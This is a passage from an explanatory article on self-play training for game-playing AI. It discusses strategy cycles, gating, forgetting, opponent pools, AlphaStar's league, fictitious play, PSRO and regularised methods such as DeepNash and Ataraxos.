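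Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the StarCraft II result. AlphaStar trained its later agents to beat the earlier ones, so the early agents look as if someone had designed them to lose. The shape may therefore come more from AlphaStar's training than from the game. The method also treats each player as a fixed strategy, whereas many trained networks choose moves partly at random. None of the board games was larger than Connect Four, so the experiments did not test chess or full-size Go.

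Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games. From over a billion records, they sampled 120,000 games a month from the chess site Lichess and added games from another server. Cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700. But their "strategies" were ranges of Elo ratings, which average over many players' styles. When two ranges had no games against each other, the researchers used the score that Elo predicts, which can't create a cycle by itself. The middle of the scale had the most players and so the most real results. Chance alone can make real results look cyclic. For example, matches among three equally strong players have a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle when there are no draws. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape from more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

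Bertrand and colleagues' method found a fully transitive game among pairs of strong Lichess players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II tournament results were less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) also found that one rating per player fits StarCraft II poorly. Its more flexible model predicted 76.6% of results correctly, compared with 71.3% for a standard rating model, but the standard model was slightly better in tennis. The fitted model violated transitivity in 70% of all groups of three StarCraft II players. That figure must refer to a stricter condition than the absence of cycles, such as requiring A to do at least as well against C as B does when A is favored over B, because at most about a quarter of the groups in any large population can be cycles.

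Strong players can also be in cycles with weak ones. In *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, Cebra and Strang (2024) mention programs that beat superhuman Go programs but lose to human amateurs. This could not happen if games consisted of neat layers, with every strategy in a higher layer beating every strategy in a lower one.

### When is a gate safe?

Czarnecki and colleagues' theory suggests that a gate is safest near a narrow top. They proved that if a population contains every strategy in one of their groups, any new strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a higher group. A gate tests a candidate against one opponent, so the guarantee applies only when the incumbent is the only member of its group. In a wider part of the game, a candidate can beat the incumbent and still belong to the same group or a lower one.

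The researchers argue that search and imitation of human play help a program start at a high skill level, where there are fewer cycles. This could explain why AlphaZero succeeded by playing only its current network. But the researchers used programs' training methods to estimate which skill levels each had to explore, assuming the hypothesis was true, and did not measure those levels. The success of a simple method therefore isn't separate evidence that there are fewer cycles at high skill levels.

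The theory also gives reason not to rely on a gate in games where good play requires mixing strategies unpredictably. In Blotto, players secretly divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and whoever has more units on a field wins it. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the groups kept growing as players got stronger, because the best play mixes many ways of dividing the units.

Cebra and Strang explain the difference mathematically. When payoffs change smoothly and the players are very similar, one direction of change usually improves play against all of them. Halving the differences between players then roughly halves the cyclic part relative to the transitive part. The exception is a point like the even mix in rock-paper-scissors, where no small change gives an advantage. Cycles can persist around such a point however similar the players are.

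Neighbouring checkpoints in a training run are usually similar, so their results against each other may look transitive even if the whole run follows a large cycle. In a disc game, players on a short arc of the circle have a clear ranking, and the cycle appears only when players from farther round are included. Developers therefore need to compare checkpoints that are far apart in training.

*ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, played saved checkpoints against a fixed pool of opponents. It notes that a program can be strong against recent opponents but still vulnerable to an older style. Each pairing lasted 200 rallies, which leaves a margin of error of about seven percentage points in an even match, so the study relied on large differences that persisted across many opponents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that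 improve themselves, recommends evaluating whole populations because cycles make progress hard to measure.

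## Do self-play programs forget, and does a gate prevent it?

Self-play programs can lose skills as they train, and a gate gives only limited protection because it tests a candidate only against the current best version. A candidate that can no longer beat some much older version may still pass. Developers can also guard against forgetting by training the program on stored games and having it play against earlier versions.

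### Forgetting and cycling

Suppose a chess program used to defend well against an early attack on its king but now loses to an old version that attacks this way. It may have forgotten the defence because training on other positions changed the parameters the defence relied on. Or it may have stopped preparing for the attack because its current opponent never attacks early, so it can use those moves for something else. In the second case, the program has changed its strategy without losing the skill, and such a change can start a cycle.

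To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could set up positions in which the attack is already under way. If the program finds the right defence there, it still has the skill. A match against the old version can't distinguish them, because the program loses either way.

Another check is to let an older network choose the moves in those positions only. If the combined player does better against the old version and no worse against the current opponent, the program gained nothing by losing the defence, which points to forgetting. If the combined player does worse against the current opponent, the program gave up the defence for better play against that opponent, as in a cycle.

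When a self-play program stops using a strategy, the positions that strategy produces stop appearing in new training games, and the network may forget how to play them.

### What a gate and a replay buffer protect

A gate can catch a forgotten skill if the incumbent exploits the weakness often enough. Suppose a candidate would normally score 60% against the incumbent, but has forgotten how to handle a situation that comes up in 4% of their games, and loses all of those games. Its score drops only to 57.6%, so it would still pass AlphaGo Zero's gate about 84% of the time, even though an opponent who could force that situation in every game would always beat it.

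Once such a candidate is promoted, the incumbent has the same weakness, so later matches are unlikely to expose it, as with Leela Chess Zero's pawn-promotion fault.

AlphaGo Zero's replay buffer gave a second kind of protection against forgetting. It held the latest 500,000 games, so the network kept training on older styles of play for a while after the program had dropped them. In the three-day run, the buffer covered about a tenth of the games. A buffer of the same size would have covered less than 2% of the 40-day run, or about 17 hours of play. Once an abandoned style's games had left the buffer, the network would no longer train on that style unless it came up again in new games.

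The stored games record which moves an old network's search preferred and who won when that network played itself. Training on them helps the current network keep judging such positions correctly, but it doesn't require the network to beat its older versions or test whether the current program would win from those positions.

### The evidence from AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's learning progressed smoothly, without the "oscillations or catastrophic forgetting" that earlier research had suggested. Their evidence was a curve of Elo ratings, based on games between versions from different stages of training. A smooth curve makes a large, general loss of skill unlikely, but it might not show the loss of a narrow skill if the program was improving at everything else.

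AlphaGo Zero dropped strategies as it trained. Ten hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move. At 47 hours it most often played a sequence that is also common among professionals, and later it played a new variation more often. These changes look like ordinary progress, and they don't show that the later networks had forgotten how to answer the earlier sequences.

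ELF OpenGo, which trained without a gate, progressed less smoothly. Tian and colleagues saw the swings in strength described earlier even in games against three fixed opponents, the weakest of which played at the level of an advanced amateur.

They also tested one skill directly, using 100 positions that involved ladders. A ladder is a long forced sequence in which one player chases a group of stones, sometimes across the whole board, and a stone far away can decide whether the chase succeeds. The network's handling of ladders fluctuated throughout training. It generally improved while the learning rate stayed the same, got worse after each reduction, and then recovered. The network still made mistakes late in training, even with four times as much search.

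Because the test started from set positions, the declines look more like forgetting than cycling. But the network may never have understood ladders very well. Tian and colleagues suspect that networks like this one, which build their view of the board from small local patterns, memorize particular ladders instead of learning a general rule. Further training may easily disrupt that kind of knowledge.

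AlphaGo Zero's smoother progress isn't good evidence that its gate helped, because the AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo projects measured different things. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders surprisingly late, and whether its handling of them fluctuated can't be determined from its rating curve. A gate might not have helped ELF OpenGo, since a network that got worse at ladders while improving overall could still have passed.

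ELF OpenGo also used a 500,000-game buffer, but training became unstable when the researchers tried an even lower learning rate at the end of the run. A buffer protects against forgetting only if its games are varied, and the researchers suggested that these games may have come from nearly identical networks and that a larger buffer might be necessary.

### Fictitious play

A more direct defence is to train each new version against all the earlier ones. The idea goes back to fictitious play, a method for solving games that George Brown proposed in a 1949 report and published in 1951. In each round, a player chooses the best response to the opponent's average play so far.

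Suppose one program plays both sides of rock-paper-scissors, and each new version picks the best move against an equal mix of all earlier versions. Version 1 plays rock, so version 2 plays paper. Version 3 faces one rock and one paper. Paper scores 75% against that mix, scissors 50% and rock 25%, so version 3 also plays paper. Version 4 faces one rock and two papers, against which paper and scissors score equally. In this example the program keeps its current move when scores are equal, so version 4 plays paper too. Version 5 faces one rock and three papers and switches to scissors, which scores 75%.

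The table shows how many versions have played each move. The last column is the best score an opponent can get against a version picked at random from all versions.

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | paper | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | scissors | 75% |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | rock | 65% |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | paper | 61% |
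| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | scissors | 58% |
| 100 | 28 | 36 | 36 | scissors | 54% |

The newest version still cycles through the moves, staying with each one a little longer than the last time. It always plays a single move, so an opponent who knows which one can beat it every time. But the average of all the versions approaches the even mix, which nobody can exploit. Responding only to the previous version would have produced the endless cycle described earlier.

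Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that Brown's method works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Over time, the best payoff available against the average of a player's past choices approaches the payoff under perfect play. Her proof covers both simultaneous and alternating choices, and alternating seemed faster in her numerical examples. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the version in modern textbooks updates the players' beliefs in a different order from Brown's.

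The method's main weakness is its convergence, which an overview chapter, *Fictitious Play Algorithm*, describes as very slow. In the example above, increasing the number of versions from 100 to 10,000 reduces the best response's advantage from 4 percentage points to 0.4.

In games like chess and Go, where both players see everything, a program can in theory reach perfect play by responding only to its latest version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) notes that repeated best responses achieve this in finite two-player games if the program computes the best move in every possible position. The best final move doesn't depend on the opponent's future choices, so the first round finds it. Later rounds correct the earlier moves, working backward to the start. This generally fails in games with hidden information, such as poker.

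Real self-play programs don't have this guarantee, even in Go. They train only on the positions that come up in their games, and a network can forget what it learned about one position while learning about another.

### Fictitious play with neural networks

Heinrich and Silver adapted fictitious play to neural networks, in a method they call neural fictitious self-play. Each player has two networks:

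- The best-response network learns which moves do best against the other player's recent behaviour.
- The average network learns to imitate the moves that the best-response network has made over the course of training.

At the start of each game, each player picks its best-response network with 10% probability and its average network otherwise. Each player therefore learns mainly against the other's average strategy.

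The two networks learn from different memories. In the experiments on Leduc, a poker game played with a six-card deck, the best-response network used the most recent 200,000 steps of play. The average network used a store of 2 million past moves, filled by reservoir sampling, which gives every past move, old or new, the same chance of being kept.

This method approached perfect play in Leduc. Its exploitability fell to 0.06 in the game's payoff units, about what exact fictitious play typically reaches after 1,000 rounds. When the researchers replaced the reservoir with a sliding window that kept only recent moves, the method diverged. AlphaGo Zero's replay buffer is also a sliding window, but it doesn't have to represent an average strategy, so this failure may not carry over to Go.

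A second comparison shows that the average strategy has to be used in the training games. Heinrich and Silver trained a player that always used its latest best response, while a separate network recorded its average strategy without influencing play. Neither strategy came close to perfect play. The researchers attributed this to the training games, which covered a narrow range of situations and were too similar to one another.

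In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, the method lost to the top three programs from a 2014 competition by only 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand.

### Which past versions make good opponents?

Most large self-play projects keep an opponent pool of earlier versions and have the newest network play some of its games against them, rather than training a separate average network. The developers have to decide how old those opponents can be.

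Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* with simulated sumo wrestlers that try to knock each other over or push each other out of a ring. The wrestlers had either a four-legged body, the Ant, or a two-legged one, the Humanoid. For each body, the researchers trained four agents, each against opponents from a different stretch of its training history. They then played the four against one another and averaged the results over many points in training. Each win rate is based on 800 games, and the games neither agent won were draws.

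| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth of history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version produced the fewest wins for both the Ant and the Humanoid. The Ant won most often when its training opponents were drawn from the whole history of versions, and the Humanoid when they were drawn from the most recent half. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a randomly moving Ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, but a randomly moving Humanoid falls over within a few steps, so the agent learned very little from playing the earliest Humanoids.

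The differences for the Humanoid are large, but the study compared only one agent per setting, and the researchers saw behaviour vary with the random starting point. The agents also faced only each other in this test, so the results don't show how they would do against unfamiliar opponents.

Choosing opponents evenly from the whole history also gives the earliest versions the most games. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) explains that the longer a version has been in the pool, the more chances it has had to be chosen. If a program plays one game against a randomly chosen past version each time it adds a version, then by the time the pool has 1,000 members, the first will have played about 7.5 games on average and the 500th about 0.7. The first versions often play almost at random, so the paper proposes a rule that favours later ones.

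### OpenAI Five's opponent pool

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, was trained using a rule for choosing opponents that adjusts to the results. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the latest network played itself in 80% of training games and past versions in the other 20%. They included past versions to avoid what they call "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against many kinds of opponent because a few strategies are enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

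OpenAI Five couldn't rely on a large store of old games as AlphaGo Zero did. Its training slowed, sometimes severely, when the data came from a network more than a few versions old, and it learned best when it used each piece of data about once or less. Playing past versions gave the program fresh games against old strategies.

The system added the current network to the pool every ten iterations of training. Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the chance of choosing it, pᵢ, was proportional to e^(qᵢ). A new member started with the highest score in the pool. If the current network beat a past version, that version's score went down:

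qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N · pᵢ)

N is the number of versions in the pool. If the past version won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by pᵢ compensates for the system choosing some versions less often than others. A version with a tenth of the usual chance of selection plays a tenth as many games, but each defeat lowers its score by ten times as much. On average, a version's score therefore falls at a rate that depends only on how often it loses when it plays.

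Suppose the pool stays at 100 versions for 10,000 games. A version's score will drop by about 1 point if it always loses and by about 0.5 if it wins half its games. If two such versions started with equal scores, the stronger one is now about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen.

This means fewer games against opponents that are no longer challenging. When OpenAI Five was improving quickly, its old versions soon became what the researchers called "worthless" as opponents, and their scores fell. When progress slowed, it played a wider range of past versions.

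The latest network kept generating games even if it lost to past versions, so the rule isn't a gate. The rule could still miss some forgetting. If an old version's score is already very low when the program loses a skill, the program may seldom play that version, and the score doesn't rise when the old version wins.

After the match against the champions, OpenAI let the public play the program for four days to see whether people could find weaknesses. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. This is good evidence that the program could handle varied opponents, but it doesn't show how much the opponent pool contributed, because the researchers also randomized many parts of the training games. They also chose many details of the system without testing each one fully, so the 80–20 split may not be the best.

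### QZero's history score

Past versions can also be used only to measure progress. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents QZero, a Go program that trains without a gate or search. Its latest network plays itself to produce training data, while a separate part of the system plays that network against past ones. The results of those matches don't affect which network generates the training games.

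The system records each past network's last ten games against whichever network was the latest at the time. The past network's history score is the share of those games that the newer network won. Liu and Wang add up these scores for all past networks and plot the total over time. The curve was nearly straight over five months of training on seven graphics processors, which they took as a sign of steady improvement. The program also reached a strong amateur level on an online Go site.

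The straight line is weaker evidence, since the total can rise simply because the pool grows. If every network were equally strong, each history score would average 0.5, and adding networks at a steady rate would still produce a straight line. Dividing the total by the number of past networks would remove this problem.

Forgetting could also be missed in the total, since wins over other old networks might offset losses to one group of them. The separate scores are more useful for finding a lost skill. Ten games are too few to judge a single past network, because chance alone typically moves the score between equally strong networks by about 16 percentage points. But a drop in score against many networks from the same period would be a clear warning.

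## What did AlphaStar's league do that a gate could not?

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained against agents that were themselves trained only to beat it. Unlike a gate, which keeps only one of two players, AlphaStar's league kept both when one of these specialists beat the main agent. The main agent then went on training against that specialist. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the resulting program ranked above 99.8% of human players. Other programs have since beaten the best humans at games with hidden information without using a league.

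### Why plain self-play was unreliable in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies in real time. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10^26 possibilities.

Players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough. Suppose a player can open with an early attack, a strong defence or rapid economic growth. The attack beats growth, the defence beats the attack, and growth beats the defence, because the defender has spent resources on protection it didn't need. If both players could see everything, each could adjust in time. Because they can't, they have to guess or send scouts, so every predictable opening has a counter. A gate could promote these three openings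 in turn forever.

Self-play also has trouble discovering new strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units gets worse if it starts building aircraft before it knows how to use them, so training discourages the attempt.

DeepMind used the league to deal with the cycles and human games to help with discovery. Every agent started as a network trained to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. Later training penalized agents for departing from this human-like play and sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for following strategies taken from human games.

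### Who plays whom

The league trained twelve agents at once and regularly saved frozen copies of them, which served as opponents from then on. It had almost 900 of these copies, called players, by the end.

| Role | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3, one per race) | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | never |
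| Main exploiter (3) | current main agents | after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | every time |
| League exploiter (6) | all past players | after beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter looks for a weakness in the current main agents. A single trick is enough, because it doesn't have to be a good all-round player. While it is winning fewer than 20% of its games, it plays about half of them against past versions of the main agents, which are easier to beat. After the league saves a copy, the exploiter starts again from the imitation network, which makes it more likely to find a different trick. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle.

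AlphaStar's league also uses a win-rate threshold, but only to decide when to save an exploiter early. The threshold is 70%, which corresponds to a lead of about 147 Elo points, far more than AlphaGo Zero's gate required. An exploiter that never reaches it still joins the league when its time runs out. The main agents have no threshold and keep training whether they win or lose, while the league saves copies of them on a fixed schedule.

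Exploiters also provide information that a gating match can't. An exploiter is trained to find a best response to the main agent, so its win rate against that agent is a lower bound on the win rate of a true best response. A candidate in a gate is usually a slightly altered version of the incumbent, trained on the incumbent's games, and may never try the strategy that would beat it.

### How the league chooses past opponents

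The equal weights of fictitious play waste many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play, chooses opponents according to the agent's current results against them. If w_B is agent A's win rate against past player B, the probability that A meets B is

P(B) = f(w_B) / Σ f(w_C)

where the sum runs over all the past players C that A could meet. The league uses two versions of the function f:

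f_hard(w) = (1 − w)^p and f_var(w) = w(1 − w)

The first favours the opponents that beat A most often, and a higher p strengthens that preference. Main agents normally use it. The second favours opponents close to A's own level. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use it because they may learn little from games against much stronger opponents.

Suppose A has three past opponents, which it beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games:

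| A's win rate | Equal weights | f_hard, p = 1 | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The difference matters most when the league contains one exploiter among many easy opponents. If A beats 99 past players in 95% of games but beats an exploiter in only 10%, equal weights would give the exploiter 1% of A's games. With f_hard, the exploiter gets 15% when p is 1 and 77% when p is 2. A could have a high average win rate without learning to beat the exploiter, but f_hard keeps matching A against it often until A's results against it improve.

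The league also keeps updating its win-rate estimates, so if a main agent can no longer beat an old player, that player's share of the games goes up again. OpenAI Five's rule lacked this correction.

### What the league added in tests

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in shorter runs of 10 billion steps, on one map and with Protoss playing Protoss. They measured the main agent's Elo against a fixed set of test agents, and also "relative population performance", the score one league's best mixture of players gets against another's.

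| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped on both measures. The size of the Elo gain is less clear, partly because the paper prints its rating formula with e in place of 10, as the AlphaGo Zero paper did. A 284-point lead means an expected score of 84% on the usual scale, but only 67% with the printed formula. The test agents also included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured agents that had trained against exploiters.

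A second set of runs, without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over the run.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half prioritised, half latest version | 1,540 | 71% |

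Plain self-play finished only 21 rating points behind the best method, so the ratings would hardly have revealed a problem. Yet at a typical moment in training, some earlier version beat the self-play agent more than half the time. A gate that compared each version only with the one before could easily have missed this. The losses could come from forgetting, from cycles or from both.

Agents that played only past versions avoided that weakness but had much lower ratings, though they might have caught up in a longer run. Mixing in self-play gave the agent strong opponents from the start and still avoided the weakness.

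Human data made a larger difference than the league. The agent reached a rating of 149 without human data and 1,540 with it, in an otherwise identical setup. Adding the exploiters raised the rating from there by 284 points.

In the full run, the league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one player was an exploiter. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The 3 million cycles show that StarCraft II has plenty of strategies that counter one another, but since the exploiters were specialists by design, the count doesn't show how common cycles are among ordinary players.

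Vinyals and colleagues also computed the Nash equilibrium among all the players in the league at each stage of training. The equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players, which suggests that old strategies had not become effective again. Over the same period, the main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents did better against 17 strategies kept out of training. But each exploiter had a limited number of steps, so its failure might mean the remaining weaknesses were harder to find.

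### The human ladder and the cost

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the official online ladder, against people who had agreed to take part. The final agents won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. All three were rated Grandmaster, the highest division. The networks that only imitated humans had ranked above 84% of players.

These games are good evidence of strength against varied opponents, but they are a weak test of whether the league achieved its main purpose. Opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar and couldn't study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agents in repeated play. They also didn't put an agent trained without exploiters on the ladder.

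Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs (384 in total) for 44 days and played 16,000 games at a time. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so about three-quarters of the hardware went into training opponents, a far larger share than AlphaGo Zero used for its gate.

### The general scheme behind leagues

Two years before AlphaStar's paper, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described a general method called policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response. The method works as follows:

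1. Start with a small population, such as one player that moves at random.
2. Play the members against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture, which gives each member a probability of being the next opponent.
4. Train a new player to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new player to the population, fill in its results and return to step 3.

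Different mixtures produce different training methods. If all the weight is on the newest member, each player learns to beat only the last one, as in the endless cycle described earlier. Equal weights give fictitious play, and a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table gives an older method called double oracle. AlphaStar's league is related to this scheme, and its exploiters and prioritised matches determine whom each agent should learn to beat. A gate uses only one entry from the table, the candidate's score against the incumbent.

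Double oracle solves rock-paper-scissors in three rounds:

| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | always rock | paper | 100% |
| Rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 100% |
| Rock, paper, scissors | one-third each | any move | 50% |

Double oracle keeps all three strategies instead of cycling through them as a gate would. The mixture is completely exploitable until double oracle adds the last strategy, and then it becomes impossible to exploit.

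In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium if every best response is exact. Each round either adds a strategy that the population lacked or finds that nothing beats the mixture, which is then an equilibrium. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, the method has to add every strategy in the game. Even tic-tac-toe has too many strategies to list, so the guarantee is little help in predicting how long the method will take on a large game.

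The guarantee also disappears when a neural network learns the best response, because it usually finds only an approximate one. If a new player fails to beat the mixture, the mixture may have no weakness, or the new player may not have trained long enough. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports this problem in a StarCraft II project that tried to rebuild AlphaStar's league with less computing power. Giving the exploiters as many steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days per training period. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent and fell further behind as it improved.

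Lanctot and colleagues tested their method and a faster parallel version on Leduc, a small poker game. Both became less exploitable faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but then levelled off and finished more exploitable. The researchers think neural fictitious self-play did better in the end because it learns an average strategy for every situation, whereas their methods choose one complete player at the start of each game. Their methods won more against weak fixed opponents, perhaps because they had trained specifically to find flaws.

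The same study gives clear evidence that agents can adapt too closely to a single training partner. The researchers repeatedly trained pairs of agents from scratch in a game where the two score points by hitting each other with light beams. When they then paired agents from different runs, the average reward fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. With a ten-level population, it fell by only 5.5% and 15%.

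### Regularised self-play in Stratego

DeepMind's next major program for a game with hidden information, DeepNash, did not use a league. It played Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that training against past versions helps but lacks theoretical foundations and is hard to tune.

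DeepNash changes the rewards so that learning settles down instead of circling. The method, regularised Nash dynamics, repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference strategy for each player. Charge a player for making a move more often than its reference does, and pay it when the opponent does so.
2. Let both players learn under these modified rewards until they stop changing.
3. Make the strategies they have reached the new references, and start again.

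If player i makes move a and the opponent makes move b, player i's modified reward is

r′ = r − η · ln(π_i(a) / ref_i(a)) + η · ln(π_j(b) / ref_j(b))

Here r is the original reward, π_i(a) is how often player i makes move a, ref_i(a) is how often that player's reference makes it, and j is the opponent. η sets how strong the pull toward the references is.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Perfect play is to show heads half the time. Starting from references that show heads 99.9% of the time, with η at 0.2, the players settle at 90% and 26% heads. Repeating the calculation with those as the new references gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%.

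The method keeps an earlier strategy as its reference, but uses it only to limit how far the new strategy moves, never as an opponent. In simple games, the sequence of strategies provably reaches a Nash equilibrium. DeepNash only approximates the steps with a neural network, and nobody can calculate its exploitability in a game as large as Stratego.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and came third in its rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had left the site by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

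### A large comparison on smaller games

Many researchers believed that games with hidden information needed something more elaborate than ordinary self-play. To test this, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared seven methods on five games small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. The games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

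Three of the methods were standard policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that moves leading to better results become more likely. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, shows how such a method can avoid cycles. At each decision, it chooses the new strategy π that maximises

average value of the moves − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_old)

KL measures how different two strategies are. The first penalty pulls the program towards a fixed reference ρ, such as choosing every move equally often, which stops it from becoming too predictable. The second keeps the program close to its previous version, limiting the size of every change in advance, whereas a gate rejects a harmful change after a match.

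Across 7,000 training runs, no other method outperformed the standard ones. Policy-space response oracles did poorly on most games, although some runs found perfect play in one version of Hex. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's method came close to the standard methods in a few cases but usually did worse. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, then retrained the best five with ten new random starting points.

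This is strong evidence that simple methods should be tested fairly, but weaker evidence against leagues. Four of the five games are similar, and the researchers tested the original version of policy-space response oracles rather than its many successors or AlphaStar's league. Each run also lasted only 10 million steps, a thousandth as long as AlphaStar's short tests, which disadvantages a method that has to train a new player from scratch in every round. Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not shown their hypothesis to be true, and that other settings or longer runs might change the ranking.

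Theory offers some support for the simpler approach. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that one policy-gradient method approaches the equilibrium of a regularised game through self-play. The proof covers the best version produced during training, which may not be the last, so a developer would still need a way to find it.

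### Superhuman play without a league

Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, Ataraxos, has much stronger results than DeepNash. It trained by self-play, with strong regularisation and large updates early in training and less of both later. The researchers found that reducing the regularisation too quickly brought rapid early gains but often left the program easy to exploit, while reducing it too cautiously left the program weak.

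In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. That made the match a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games, though even a great human player may be far from a best response. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship.

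Sokota and colleagues put the training cost at under $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos also searches ahead during a match, which DeepNash did not, so self-play does not account for all of the improvement. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, the network without search still won a 50-game series against Niemeijer by 26 to 21, with 3 draws.

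Generals.io provides a closer comparison with StarCraft II. It is a real-time game in which players expand across a grid they can only partly see and try to capture the opponent's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network only against its current self, without human games or an opponent pool. Training took seven days on four GPUs. The program then led all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The first of these players had more than 250 games to find a reliable counter.

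The program still used a win-rate threshold, but only to decide when to make training harder. It started with the two bases close together and moved them further apart once the network won at least 60% of 512 games against random play.

The version of the program that played humans also drew on earlier networks, since its parameters were a moving average over roughly the last thousand updates. After the early part of training, this version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the newest network. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging helps the program retain ways of dealing with opponents it no longer meets, although they didn't test that explanation separately.

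Ataraxos and the Generals.io program show that superhuman play in a large game with hidden information doesn't require a league. Neither project trained a version with exploiters for comparison, so a league might still have helped. Generals.io is also much simpler than StarCraft II, with one kind of army unit and no races.

Regularisation alone may not explain why these programs succeeded while AlphaStar's self-play agent was prone to forgetting, because AlphaStar's training already included a reward for varied play and a penalty for departing from human play. The newer programs' schedules may have made the difference, or StarCraft II may have more counter-strategies for an agent to retain. Training a StarCraft II agent with Ataraxos's method, and then training exploiters against it, would help distinguish these explanations.

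## Does beating the previous version show real progress?

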